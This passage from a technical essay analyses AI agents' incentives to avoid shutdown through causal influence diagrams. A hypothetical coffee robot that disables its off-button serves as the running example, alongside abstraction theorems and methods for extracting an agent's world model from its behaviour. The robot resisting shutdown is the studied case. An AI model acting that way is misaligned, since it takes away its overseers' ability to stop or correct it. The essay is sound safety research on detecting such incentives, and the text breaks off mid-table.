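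Merging variables can also create a path that isn't in the finer graph. Suppose the decision affects A, and B affects utility, but A does not affect B. For example, disabling the button turns on a warning light in the control room, where the operator presses the button. Nobody cares about the light, and it doesn't affect the press. If a designer merges the light and the press into "the state of the control room", the graph has a path from the robot's decision through the control room to shutdown and utility. The designer can check for this error by splitting the node again and testing whether the light affects the press.

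A warning that is false under the designer's graph may still be correct about the agent. If the robot thinks in terms of "the state of the control room", it may expect that changing the light will prevent presses, and so try to change it.

Merging can also create a cycle. The robot's battery charge in the morning affects how many deliveries the robot makes, and the deliveries affect the charge in the evening. If one node stands for both charges, an arrow runs from the battery to the deliveries and another runs back. None of the tests apply to a graph with a cycle. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) has a similar example with three variables. If we group the first with the third and keep the second separate, no acyclic coarse model matches the fine one exactly, although one can match it approximately. The designer can avoid the cycle by keeping the morning and evening charges separate,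 or by merging the deliveries into the same node as the charges.

Merging variables is riskier when the question is whether an agent will obey. In the harm example, suppose an analyst merges the agent's estimate of harm and the actual harm into one variable, "harmfulness of the job". The merged variable keeps the estimate's information link, so the graph shows the agent observing the actual harm. Like any extra information link from harm, this makes the test wrongly rule out a response incentive on the press. An analyst should therefore not merge a variable that the agent observes with one that it doesn't.

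Merging the decision with its immediate effect is also a mistake. If one node stands for both the action the robot picks and the action it carries out, the graph cannot represent an operator's override, and Langlois and Everitt's learning algorithms would all look the same.

### Dropping a variable

An analyst who drops a variable can keep its effects or lose them. To keep them, the analyst draws an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects. This is latent projection. If we project shutdown out of the coffee robot's graph, the press and the decision both point straight to utility, and the utility function becomes

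U = 1 − B × (1 − D) − 0.05 × D.

Disabling the button still earns 0.95 and leaving it alone 0.80, so the smaller model predicts the same choice. (The averaging robot's model goes one step further and drops the press as well.)

After projection, a path connects two remaining variables exactly when one did in the original graph, because each new arrow stands for a route through the dropped variable. But once shutdown is dropped, the analyst can no longer use the graph to check whether the robot has an incentive to control it. The missing node is not evidence that the robot lacks that incentive.

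*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) proves that an analyst can drop a variable that has no effects within the model without changing any prediction about the remaining variables. If the model has no cycles, the analyst can also drop a variable that has effects, provided that none of the interventions of interest acts on it. An instrumental control incentive on shutdown is defined by what would happen if shutdown took a different value, so an analyst testing for one has to keep shutdown in the model.

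The second result requires a model that allows unmodelled factors to be dependent, because dropping a common cause of two variables generally makes the unmodelled factors behind them dependent. Rubenstein and colleagues allow this, but the usual definition of a structural causal game, which *Discovering Agents* sets out, requires the unmodelled factors to be independent.

In the harm example, harm affects both the press and utility, and the agent sees only the press. If we project harm out, no arrow runs between the press and utility, but a hidden common cause still connects them. If the analyst draws only the arrows and leaves out this common cause, the only path from the press to utility runs through the decision, and conditioning on the decision blocks it. The test then gives the press no value of information and implies that the agent needn't respond to it, but the agent actually earns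 0.60 if it sees the press and 0.40 if it doesn't.

The simplest remedy for a hidden common cause is to keep it in the graph even if nobody can measure it. Another is to mark the hidden connection with a two-headed arrow and treat it as a fork. Neither is needed to rule out an instrumental control incentive, because the proof that a missing directed path rules it out does not rely on the unmodelled factors being independent.

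Projection also fails for a variable that the agent observes. If we drop the press and connect its cause to its effect, we get an information link from harm to the decision. This would cause no problem for an agent with a fixed policy, because the policy and the operator's errors together determine how the decision depends on harm. But in an influence diagram the policy has not yet been chosen, and the new link lets the agent choose policies that it could not carry out. The best of these earns 0.70, but the agent can get only 0.60.

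Deletion removes the variable without drawing any new arrows. If we delete shutdown, the only remaining effect of disabling the button is a loss to the robot, so the graph predicts that the robot will leave the button alone. This is the same mistake as overlooking all of the variable's arrows. Any path that remains in the smaller graph is real, but a missing path shows a lack of influence only if the deleted variable had no effects. Deletion is therefore safe for very few variables, such as a warning light that nobody looks at.

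### A robot that does not distinguish breakdowns from button presses

An agent's model can also have the right number of variables and the right arrows but treat different values of a variable as the same.

Suppose a coffee robot still stops on 20% of days, but now it breaks down on 17% of days and the operator presses the button on only 3%, never on the same day as a breakdown. A fine model gives the robot's state three values: running, broken down, and stopped by the operator. The robot's own model has only "on" and "off". Disabling the button lowers the robot's utility by 0.05, and the robot believes that disabling it prevents every "off".

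| The robot's action | True chance of "off" | Chance in the robot's model | True expected utility | Utility the robot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disables the button | 0.17 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The robot disables the button and ends up 0.02 worse off than if it had left the button alone. A designer who knows the true figures and assumes that the robot does too would predict that it won't disable the button. The path test can't detect this disagreement because the arrows run from the decision through the robot's state to utility in both models.

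The robot can correct its estimate without learning to tell breakdowns from presses, by counting how often it is off after disabling the button. It gets 17%, expects 0.78 from disabling it, and leaves the button alone from then on. But the count is right only for that mix of breakdowns and presses. Suppose a mechanic services the robot and breakdowns fall to 7%, while a new operator raises presses to 13%. The robot is still off on 20% of days, so nothing in its daily experience prompts a recount. Disabling the button would now earn 0.88, but the robot still expects 0.78.

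Disabling the button is worthwhile if the operator presses it on more than 5% of days, however often the robot breaks down. Under the robot's original model, disabling it was worthwhile whenever the robot was off on more than 5% of days for any reason. The two rules give different answers when the operator presses the button on fewer than 5% of days but the robot is off on more than 5%. So merging the two kinds of stop into one value is harmless if disabling the button prevents both kinds or neither. Otherwise, it is harmless only while the mix of presses and breakdowns stays close to the one in which the robot learned.

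A designer who suspects this problem should replace "off" with the finer variable instead of adding "stopped by the operator" beside it. *Discovering Agents* recommends that variables be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A robot cannot be both on and stopped by the operator, so an intervention that sets the two variables separately may be meaningless.

### When a coarse model is faithful

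Rubenstein and colleagues give a general test for whether two models describe the same system at different levels of detail. We start with a list of interventions on the fine model, a rule that translates fine states into coarse ones, and a rule that translates the interventions. There are then two ways to predict the effect of an intervention:

1. Intervene in the fine model and translate the result.
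2. Translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model.

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention on the list. The robot's on–off model passes this test for leaving the button alone, where both routes give a probability of 0.20. It fails for disabling the button, where the first route gives a 0.17 chance of "off" and the second gives 0. After the robot has counted, the model passes in both cases.

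Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one fine intervention, and the translation must preserve order: if one fine intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation. Suppose the coarse model records only the sum of two numbers, and the first number is 1 unless an intervention changes it. Setting the second number to 0 translates as "set the sum to 1", and setting both numbers to 0 translates as "set the sum to 0". This translation does not preserve order, because setting both numbers to 0 includes setting the second to 0, but setting the sum to 0 does not include setting it to 1.

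Their example of a bad merge is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Experiments on whether it did harm gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on the heart, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite results. The robot's "off" would fail in a similar way if breakdowns, but not presses, led to repair bills.

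Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformations are too easy to come by. If the list contains only "do nothing", and each model has a single possible outcome, then two completely unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. They propose a series of stricter conditions:

- In a uniform transformation, every probability distribution over the fine model's unmodelled factors has a matching distribution for the coarse model.
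- In an abstraction, the translation of states also determines the translation of interventions, and every coarse state corresponds to some fine state.
- In a strong abstraction, the coarse model allows every intervention on its variables, and each has a counterpart in the fine model.
- In a constructive abstraction, the fine variables also fall into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, with perhaps one more group that the analyst drops.

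The robot that counted has a model that is exact for one environment. A better on–off model would keep the causes distinct within its unmodelled factor. The robot would be off if the factor were "breakdown", or if it were "press" and the button worked. This model has the same two visible values, but only its probabilities need to change when the mechanic and the new operator arrive. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a related example where a coarse variable is "on" if either of two fine variables is. Under this merging rule, one coarse model counts as an abstraction and another does not, so an analyst who has settled how to merge the variables still has to check the functions.

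Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) singles it out as particularly useful for AI models. But *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, so a good coarse variable need not correspond to its own separate group of fine variables.

The list of interventions matters just as much when analyzing agents. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a campaign can run two advertisements to influence 99 voters in three groups that react differently. A model with one vote total for each group correctly predicts the effects of the advertisements, but it has no obvious way to represent an intervention on a single voter. If an AI system ran the campaign and could write to voters individually, this coarse model would leave out most of what the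 system could do.

Requiring a match in a single environment is often too weak, and requiring one in every possible environment is usually too strict for real data. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, instead require the two routes to agree across a chosen range of environments. For models that match only approximately, they measure the gap between the two routes, called the abstraction error. Their method starts with data from one environment and searches for the translation with the smallest error in the worst nearby environment. They report that it handles shifts between environments and some mistakes in the models better than earlier methods do. It assumes linear translations and independent unmodelled factors, which excludes models with hidden common causes.

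A small abstraction error does not guarantee the right prediction about an agent. If we measure the error by the chance of "off", the robot's count is wrong by 0.10 after the mechanic's visit. But the original choice was between 0.80 and 0.78, so even an error of 0.03 could have reversed it. With a wider gap between the two actions, a much larger error would not have changed the choice.

In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) raise a similar objection to an automatic method for finding coarse variables. They argue that the method merges some things a decision-maker has practical reasons to keep apart and separates others a decision-maker could merge. They propose a version that takes utility into account.

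Their work is about as close as this literature comes to the designer's problem. It is hard to find a theorem on when a coarse influence diagram has the same incentives as a fine one, and in 2022 *Discovering Agents* left the general question of dropping variables from such graphs to future work. For an agent that observes nothing before it decides, like the coffee robot, the best action is the same in both models if the coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one, its list of interventions includes each of the agent's actions, and utility remains a separate variable. This follows directly from the definitions, because every action then has the same expected utility in both models. But it doesn't settle instrumental control incentives, which depend on nested counterfactuals, and Rubenstein and colleagues point out that they have not dealt with counterfactuals.

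### How the choice of variables determines what counts as a decision

The designer has so far assumed that the robot's action is the decision and the delivery is its goal. *Discovering Agents* tries to establish such facts by experiment. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

For every ordinary variable, the method adds a mechanism variable that records how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism, for example by rewiring the button so that disabling it does nothing, gives the robot time to adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. To find out whether the robot values a variable for its own sake, the experimenter cuts that variable off from everything downstream and repeats the test. Once shutdown no longer affects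 deliveries, the robot's policy stops responding to changes in how shutdown comes about, so avoiding shutdown was only a means of making deliveries. This procedure recovers the correct diagram under fairly strong assumptions, including that the agent always adapts optimally.

The answer is relative to the variables that the experimenter includes. An example in the paper has a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct:

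| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these is wrong. If the experimenter leaves out a decision variable, the "decision" label moves to the variables it affects, and if the experimenter leaves out a utility variable, the "utility" label moves to the variables that affect it.

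If the coffee robot's graph left out the delivery, shutdown would become a utility node, and the robot would seem to want to keep running for its own sake. The prediction from this graph would be right as long as running was the only way to get the coffee delivered. If a colleague offered to carry the coffee and let the robot have the credit, a robot that wanted deliveries would no longer mind being switched off, but a robot that wanted to keep running would still mind.

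An analyst can also include or leave out the process that created a system. If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. The same is true of most policies that stop learning after reinforcement learning. They adapted during training, so an experimenter who tests only the trained policy may find no agent.

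A coarser graph is sometimes better than a finer one. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the best estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that an analyst could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent, with accurate estimates as its goal. In that graph, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so the system seems to have no reason to control either. *Discovering Agents* rejects the graph because the actor is an agent too, and the single-agent tests don't apply to two agents. A coarser graph that treats the whole system as one agent is accurate, and it admits instrumental control incentives on both the state and the reward.

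Ordinary influence diagrams also leave out mechanism variables, which can hide an incentive. In Everitt and colleagues' recommender, for example, users' changed opinions can affect the system through the model that predicts clicks. Adding mechanism variables reveals this effect, because the diagram then shows that a change in how people react to posts changes the recommender's policy. *Discovering Agents* concludes that analysts can trust the graphical tests only if no mechanism except a decision's depends on another mechanism. A designer can check this by asking whether each function in the diagram would have been different if another part of the system had worked differently.

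*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in an essentially identical model without them. It proposes a measure of goal-directedness that comes in degrees and needs only the ordinary variables. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a system really is an agent. It matters less to a designer who wants to predict what a robot will do about a button, as long as the designer states which variables the prediction uses and whether the robot is still learning.

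### Carrying a utility function over to new variables

An agent may replace its variables after the designer has defined its goal in terms of the old ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In one of its examples, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms for its utility function to apply to.

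One option is to define utility by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its world model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent might manipulate its sensor readings instead of changing the world.

De Blanc's own method translates the new states into the old ones. A map gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. To find the map, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The agent should be able to predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating into the old one, applying the action there, and translating back. The two models should also predict similar observations.

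He tests this on an agent that believes its corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map found by the search matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second and fourth locations to the two old inner ones, and the new middle location to each of those inner ones with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and everything else gets 0, which is what most people would want.

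The same map would translate a goal in the interior less precisely. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the map would give the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, even though the designer may never have meant to reward the middle location.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones. It also assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck at several different answers, and he reports the best of ten runs.

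If the robot that treats every stop as "off" learned to tell breakdowns from button presses, it would face an easy case of the problem. The natural map sends both new states to "off", so both get a utility of 0. This translation doesn't help a designer who would have wanted the robot to treat a breakdown as bad but accept the operator's decision, because the old utility function never distinguished the two. The robot's behaviour still changes, because it now knows that disabling the button prevents only the presses. Disabling the button has an expected utility of 0.78, against 0.80 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone until it learns of an operator who presses it on more than 5% of days.

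## What an agent's competence shows about its causal model

The robot that treated every stop as "off" lost utility because its model was too coarse, both before and after the mix of breakdowns and presses changed. An agent that does well after many such changes can't have many mistakes like this left, at least about things that affect its utility. A designer with a correct graph might therefore expect agents' models to move closer to that graph as the agents become more robust.

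Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent does nearly as well as possible after every one of a large set of changes to its environment, its policy determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent does exactly as well as possible, its policy determines the exact model, including every arrow and probability. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. They also prove the converse, that a nearly correct causal model is enough to compute policies that do nearly as well as possible after such changes.

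### Regret and the conditions of the theorem

Regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy. The full-model robot disables the button and gets an expected utility of 0.95, so it has no regret. The missing-arrow robot gets only 0.80, so its regret is 0.15. The theorem requires the agent's regret to be at most δ after every change in the set.

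Each change is a local intervention, which alters a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are setting the press to 0 and swapping its 0 and 1. "Make the operator press whenever there is a spill" does not count, because it would create a cycle if presses caused spills, and the theorem can't assume which way the arrows run. The set also contains interventions that hide some of the agent's observations, and every mixture in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

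There are several other conditions:

- Somebody tells the agent which intervention is in force, and it picks a policy without retraining. (Working out the change for itself would be harder, so it would need at least as much knowledge.)
- The analyst knows the agent's utility function and the list of variables, which must include all common causes.
- No single decision is best in every environment.
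- The decision affects utility directly, and not by changing other variables that affect utility. Richens and Everitt call such a task "unmediated".
- The numbers in the model are not an exact coincidence. If a variable changes how much utility varies but never its average, for example, it leaves no trace in the agent's choices. Numbers drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of producing such a case.

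### Reading a probability from the point where the robot switches

Suppose the operator presses the button with probability 0.5 if there is a spill on the control-room floor and 0.1 if there isn't. Spills happen on 25% of days, so the operator presses the button on the usual 20% of days. The robot observes neither the spill nor the press. To meet the condition about unmediated tasks, we project out shutdown, so that utility depends directly on the press and the decision. Disabling the button is then worth 0.95, and leaving it alone is worth 1 minus the probability of a press, so the best choice changes when that probability reaches 0.05.

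The analyst knows this utility function but none of the probabilities, and sees only what the robot does. To find out how likely a press is after a spill, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Tell the robot that there will certainly be a spill. It disables the button.
2. Tell the robot that nobody will press the button. It leaves the button alone.
3. Mix the two. With probability q there is a spill and the operator behaves as usual, and otherwise nobody presses. Raise q from 0 until the robot switches.

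If a press follows a spill with probability p, the mixture contains a press with probability q × p. The two actions are equally good at the switching point, so q × p = 0.05, and the analyst can calculate p = 0.05 / q. The same procedure works with other settings of the spill:

| Spill | Value of q at which the robot switches | Probability of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Never | 0.50 | 0.10 |
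| As usual | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The first two rows differ, so the spill affects the press, and the arrow can't run the other way. The third row then gives the frequency of spills, which must be 25% to fit all three probabilities. The analyst has recovered the whole model without observing any spills or presses. Richens and Everitt's general proof also works backwards from utility, one variable at a time, using the probabilities already found.

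Suppose a robot's model lacks the arrow from the spill to the press. The robot expects a press with probability 0.2 whatever it is told about spills, so it switches at 0.25 in every row, and the analyst finds no arrow. But when a spill is certain and q is just below 0.25, the true probability of a press is almost 0.125. The robot leaves the button alone and earns about 0.875 when it could have earned 0.95, a regret of about 0.075. If its regret were always below 0.075, it couldn't have this model.

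The mixtures are essential here. If the analyst only ever announced a certain spill or no spill, the robot would still make the best choice both times, disabling the button, despite its mistake.

### How the error grows with regret

A robot with a little regret may switch too early or too late. If it switches at q and its regret is at most δ, the analyst knows only that p lies between (0.05 − δ) / q and (0.05 + δ) / q. The table is for a robot that happens to switch at the same points as before.

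| Maximum regret | Probability of a press after a spill | Probability of a press without a spill | Arrow from spill to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Certain |
| 0.01 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.12 | Certain |
| 0.04 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Uncertain |

The possible error is proportional to δ in this example. Richens and Everitt prove that it grows linearly in general, as long as the regret is small. They leave an arrow out if the two ranges overlap, as in the last row. The extracted graph therefore contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones, so an analyst should put back every arrow that the ranges don't rule out before applying the path test.

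Whether a regret is small depends on what is at stake. The averaging robot disables the button whatever it is told, and never loses more than 0.05 by doing so. It therefore satisfies the theorem's requirement for δ = 0.05 even though it knows nothing about presses.

Richens and Everitt tested the extraction algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a decision between two actions. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse action stayed within the regret bound. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the algorithm still found the correct arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They computed the agents' choices from the true model, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but not that trained agents are robust enough for it. Levine (2026), in *Math for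 AI Safety*, lists as an open problem how many trials an analyst needs in practice, when each trial shows a single action and not the policy's exact probabilities.

### Decisions that change the environment

Projecting out shutdown moved the wiring into the utility function, which the analyst is assumed to know. The example could therefore reveal what the robot believes about spills and presses, but not whether it believes that disabling the button works. The missing-arrow robot and the full-model robot differ in that last belief.

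To find it, we have to put shutdown back between the decision and utility. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such tasks, because the condition that rules them out mainly simplifies the proofs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2025 paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, with extending the theorems to sequences of decisions.

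A simple case shows why such an extension is plausible. Let e be the probability that a press still stops the robot after it has disabled the button. If the analyst announces a press probability of p, leaving the button alone is worth 1 − p and disabling it is worth 0.95 − p × e. The two are equal when p × (1 − e) = 0.05. A robot that switches at p = 0.05 therefore acts as if disabling always works, and one that switches at p = 0.10 acts as if it works half the time. The missing-arrow robot never switches. Even when a press is certain, it leaves the button alone and earns 0, although disabling the button would earn 0.95, so a robot with low regret for every announced p can't be missing the arrow.

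The calculation relies on the analyst knowing the robot's utility function. A robot that switches at 0.10 might instead be sure that disabling works but lose 0.10 rather than 0.05 by doing it. As Levine points out, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

### Agents that pursue many goals in one environment

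An analyst can also keep the environment fixed and change the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal and then choose actions. A goal can be a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several chains. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, so δ here is a failure rate rather than an amount of utility.

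Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and records which one it pursues. Nayebi (2026) describes a set of such goals in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The agent must try the same action in the same state many times, betting beforehand on whether a particular result will follow at most k times or more than k times. Suppose the coffee robot has to disable the button on 100 days when the operator is about to press it. If it bets that it will keep running on more than k days for every k up to 79, and on at most k days for every k from 80 upwards, the analyst can conclude that disabling the button works about 80% of the time.

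If P is the true probability of a result, Richens and colleagues prove that the extracted probability is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, chains of 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. Raising the failure rate to 0.9 raises this bound to 0.18, but lengthening the chains to 1,001 sub-goals lowers it to 0.06 again. An agent that usually fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are much harder to recover. For P = 0.001, with the original chain length and failure rate, the bound is almost 0.005, so the extracted model may be wrong by nearly five times the true probability.

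However, Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that cares only about the next step, even if the agent is optimal.

They trained agents on recordings of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer recordings could achieve longer goals. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound didn't apply. But the average error of the extracted models was still low, and it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal length. Nayebi has since proved a bound that requires only low average regret over a suitable set of goals and also covers agents that choose partly at random.

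The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a robot that nobody restarts after a shutdown. The extracted model also gives only the probabilities of the next state after each action, which may not determine the causal arrows between two variables that change in the same step. A robot could therefore pursue every goal perfectly without knowing whether spills cause presses or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

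These theorems assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so they recover the objective model. Richens and colleagues remark that the same algorithm can recover the subjective model if one assumes instead that the agent has its own model and does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards. A designer who suspects a mismatch needs this version. If the robot's bets imply an 80% chance that disabling works, and the designer knows from the wiring that it always works, then the robot's estimate is 20 percentage points too low. But the designer has to assume from the start that the robot has a subjective model.

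### Agents that must remember where they are

In the theorems about changed environments, the agent is told what has changed. Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to work it out from their own history. Suppose a robot works in two buildings, and disabling the button prevents shutdown only in the first. The robot passes a notice at the entrance that describes the wiring, then enters a lobby that looks the same in both buildings. Disabling the button gives a utility of 0.95 in the first building and 0.75 in the second, while leaving it alone gives 0.80 in either, so the robot should disable it only in the first. If the robot's memory is the same in both lobbies, it will behave the same way in both and lose utility in at least one.

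Their theorem quantifies this. Suppose the robot always reaches the lobby and never loses more than 0.01 compared with the best policy for the building, and that the right action is better by at least 0.05 in each building. If we ignore discounting, the total variation distance between the robot's memories in the two lobbies must be at least 1 − 0.01/0.05 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.6.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes one way to build such an agent, in which the agent keeps a joint belief about the present state and which change has occurred. But the coffee robot could manage with a single bit that records which notice it saw. To recover the effects of actions from an agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of extra goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next step.

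If nobody presses the button in either building, leaving it alone is best in both, and the robot doesn't need to remember the notice. An agent also has little need to distinguish between options that are nearly equal. In Nayebi's analysis, regret is measured as a fraction of the best achievable success rate. If a bet succeeds with probability 0.7 on one side and 0.3 on the other, an agent with a regret of at most 10% can choose the worse side no more than 17.5% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it can choose the worse side every time and stay within the limit.

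### An extractable model and a stored model

All these proofs show that an analyst could calculate a model from the agent's policy or memory. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Levine notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally.

Suppose a robot's only rule is to disable the button if the announced probability of a press is above 0.05. The robot has no variable for shutdown, but it makes the best choice after every announcement about presses. An analyst who knows its utility function will therefore extract a model in which disabling the button prevents shutdown. The analyst would extract the same model from the full-model robot, which uses that model to calculate its choices.

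The two robots behave differently when something changes that the analyst did not vary. Suppose both robots are told that the penalty for disabling the button has risen to 0.15 and that the probability of a press is 0.10. The full-model robot leaves the button alone, for an expected value of 0.90 rather than 0.85. The robot with the rule still disables it, because it can't work out the right choice from the extracted model as the analyst could. An extracted model therefore reliably predicts behaviour under the kinds of change that the analyst used to extract it. Under other changes, it predicts what an agent would do if it planned with that model.

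A list of rules that covered dozens of variables and all their mixtures would be enormous, so a very general agent seems more likely to store a model. That argument is about memory and training, and it doesn't follow from the theorems. Settling the question requires looking inside the network.

Extraction also does not recover counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action would do does not generally determine what would have happened under two different actions in the same case. An analyst can therefore apply the path test to an extracted graph, but may also need the functions to confirm an instrumental control incentive.

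### A button that nobody pressed in training

Suppose the designer trains the coffee robot with many floor plans, orders and spills, but the operator never presses the button. Leaving the button alone earns 1 every day and disabling it earns 0.95, so the robot leaves it alone and has no regret in any training environment. It would do the same whether it knew that disabling works, believed that it doesn't, or had no idea what the button was for. The 2024 theorem requires low regret after interventions on all the variables, including the press, so nothing about the robot's model of the button can be inferred from its training performance, however varied the floor plans, orders and spills were.

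The robot may know about the button anyway, perhaps because it has read the wiring manual. The theorem concerns how an agent would respond to a change, regardless of how it learned to. To test this, the designer could announce different press probabilities in a sandbox. But a robot with this utility function can only do well in the test by disabling the button whenever a press is likely enough. If it never disables the button, it may not know about the wiring, or its utility function may not be the one the designer assumed. If it does well, it could still be following a simple rule, and a designer who searches the network for a shutdown variable to remove may not find one.

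The result is different if shutdown doesn't affect the robot's utility, say because the operator only uses the button at night, after the last delivery. The robot can then be perfectly robust without any model of shutdown, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it has one. If the designer later adds night deliveries, shutdown begins to affect the robot's utility, and a robot that stays robust must have learned about shutdown.

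The designer also chooses the variables. If the designer forgets that a remote command can also stop the robot, none of the announcements will mention the command. The extracted model will have no variable for it, even if the robot's own model has one. Levine asks more generally whose variables an extracted model uses. He describes Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" as a first answer, because it gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into one another. That work doesn't help with the remote command, because the designer's model and the robot's make different predictions once somebody sends it.

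A robot's competence is more a reason for concern about its shutdown button than for reassurance. The more reliably the robot makes deliveries while people press, rewire and replace the button, the less its designer can count on it not knowing how to disable the button. A designer who has seen the robot in only a few environments, where nobody pressed the button, can use only its behaviour there to narrow down what it will do next.

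## Predicting behaviour when the agent's model is only partly known

An observer could in principle work out an agent's whole causal model from enough of its choices. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows that it would be enough to know how the agent ranks every possible intervention on a list of variables, including conditional ones such as "if there is a spill, disable the button, and otherwise do nothing". If the ranking obeys five axioms, then there is a causal model, a probability distribution over external factors and a utility function under which the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility.

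### Choices that would reveal the whole model

The method compares two interventions that differ in one extra step. Suppose the operator is certain to press the coffee robot's button. We ask the robot to compare disabling the button with disabling it while somebody also makes sure that the robot keeps running. The full-model robot is indifferent, because it believes that disabling the button is enough to keep it running. The missing-arrow robot prefers the second option, because it expects to stop without the extra step. The comparison therefore shows whether the robot's model has an arrow from disabling the button to shutdown.

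Most of the axioms make such comparisons behave like causal beliefs. For example, setting a variable to the value it already has must make no difference, and the causal relationships must not form a cycle. Another axiom requires the decision maker to be certain of the functions in its model. A robot that believes disabling the button has a 1% chance of working can satisfy this axiom only if the list of variables includes the state of the wiring as an external factor.

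The ranking may still fit several models. A robot that doesn't care about the warning light is indifferent between disabling the button with the light on and disabling it with the light off, so we can't tell from its preferences whether it thinks disabling the button switches on the light. Halpern and Piermont prove that the ranking determines a unique model, at least in the circumstances the agent considers possible, if and only if this kind of indifference never occurs. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives different axioms, which preferences satisfy if and only if a unique directed acyclic graph represents them.

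Observers rarely have anything like a full ranking. Three yes-or-no variables allow 27 plain interventions, because we can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. A conditional intervention picks one of these 27 for each of the eight possible states, so there are about 280 billion conditional interventions. The robot can't carry out most of them, and its behaviour shows only which available action it prefers to the others. Halpern and Piermont's result also covers only one-step decisions. Richens and colleagues' method for recovering a model from a capable agent needs no such ranking, but the observer must be able to give the agent many carefully chosen goals.

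An observer who has watched an agent in only one or a few environments can predict less about its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded in those environments, meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions there. They then consider every model that fits the observations and ask which actions the agent could choose in a different environment.

### Five types of patient

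In the medical example, the hidden factor has five equally likely values, which we can treat as five types of patient. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the other drug that the new patients take sets it to 1.

| Type | Natural blood pressure | What helps in training | What helps at pressure 1 in the true model | What helps at pressure 1 in the alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
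| B | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| C | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| D | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
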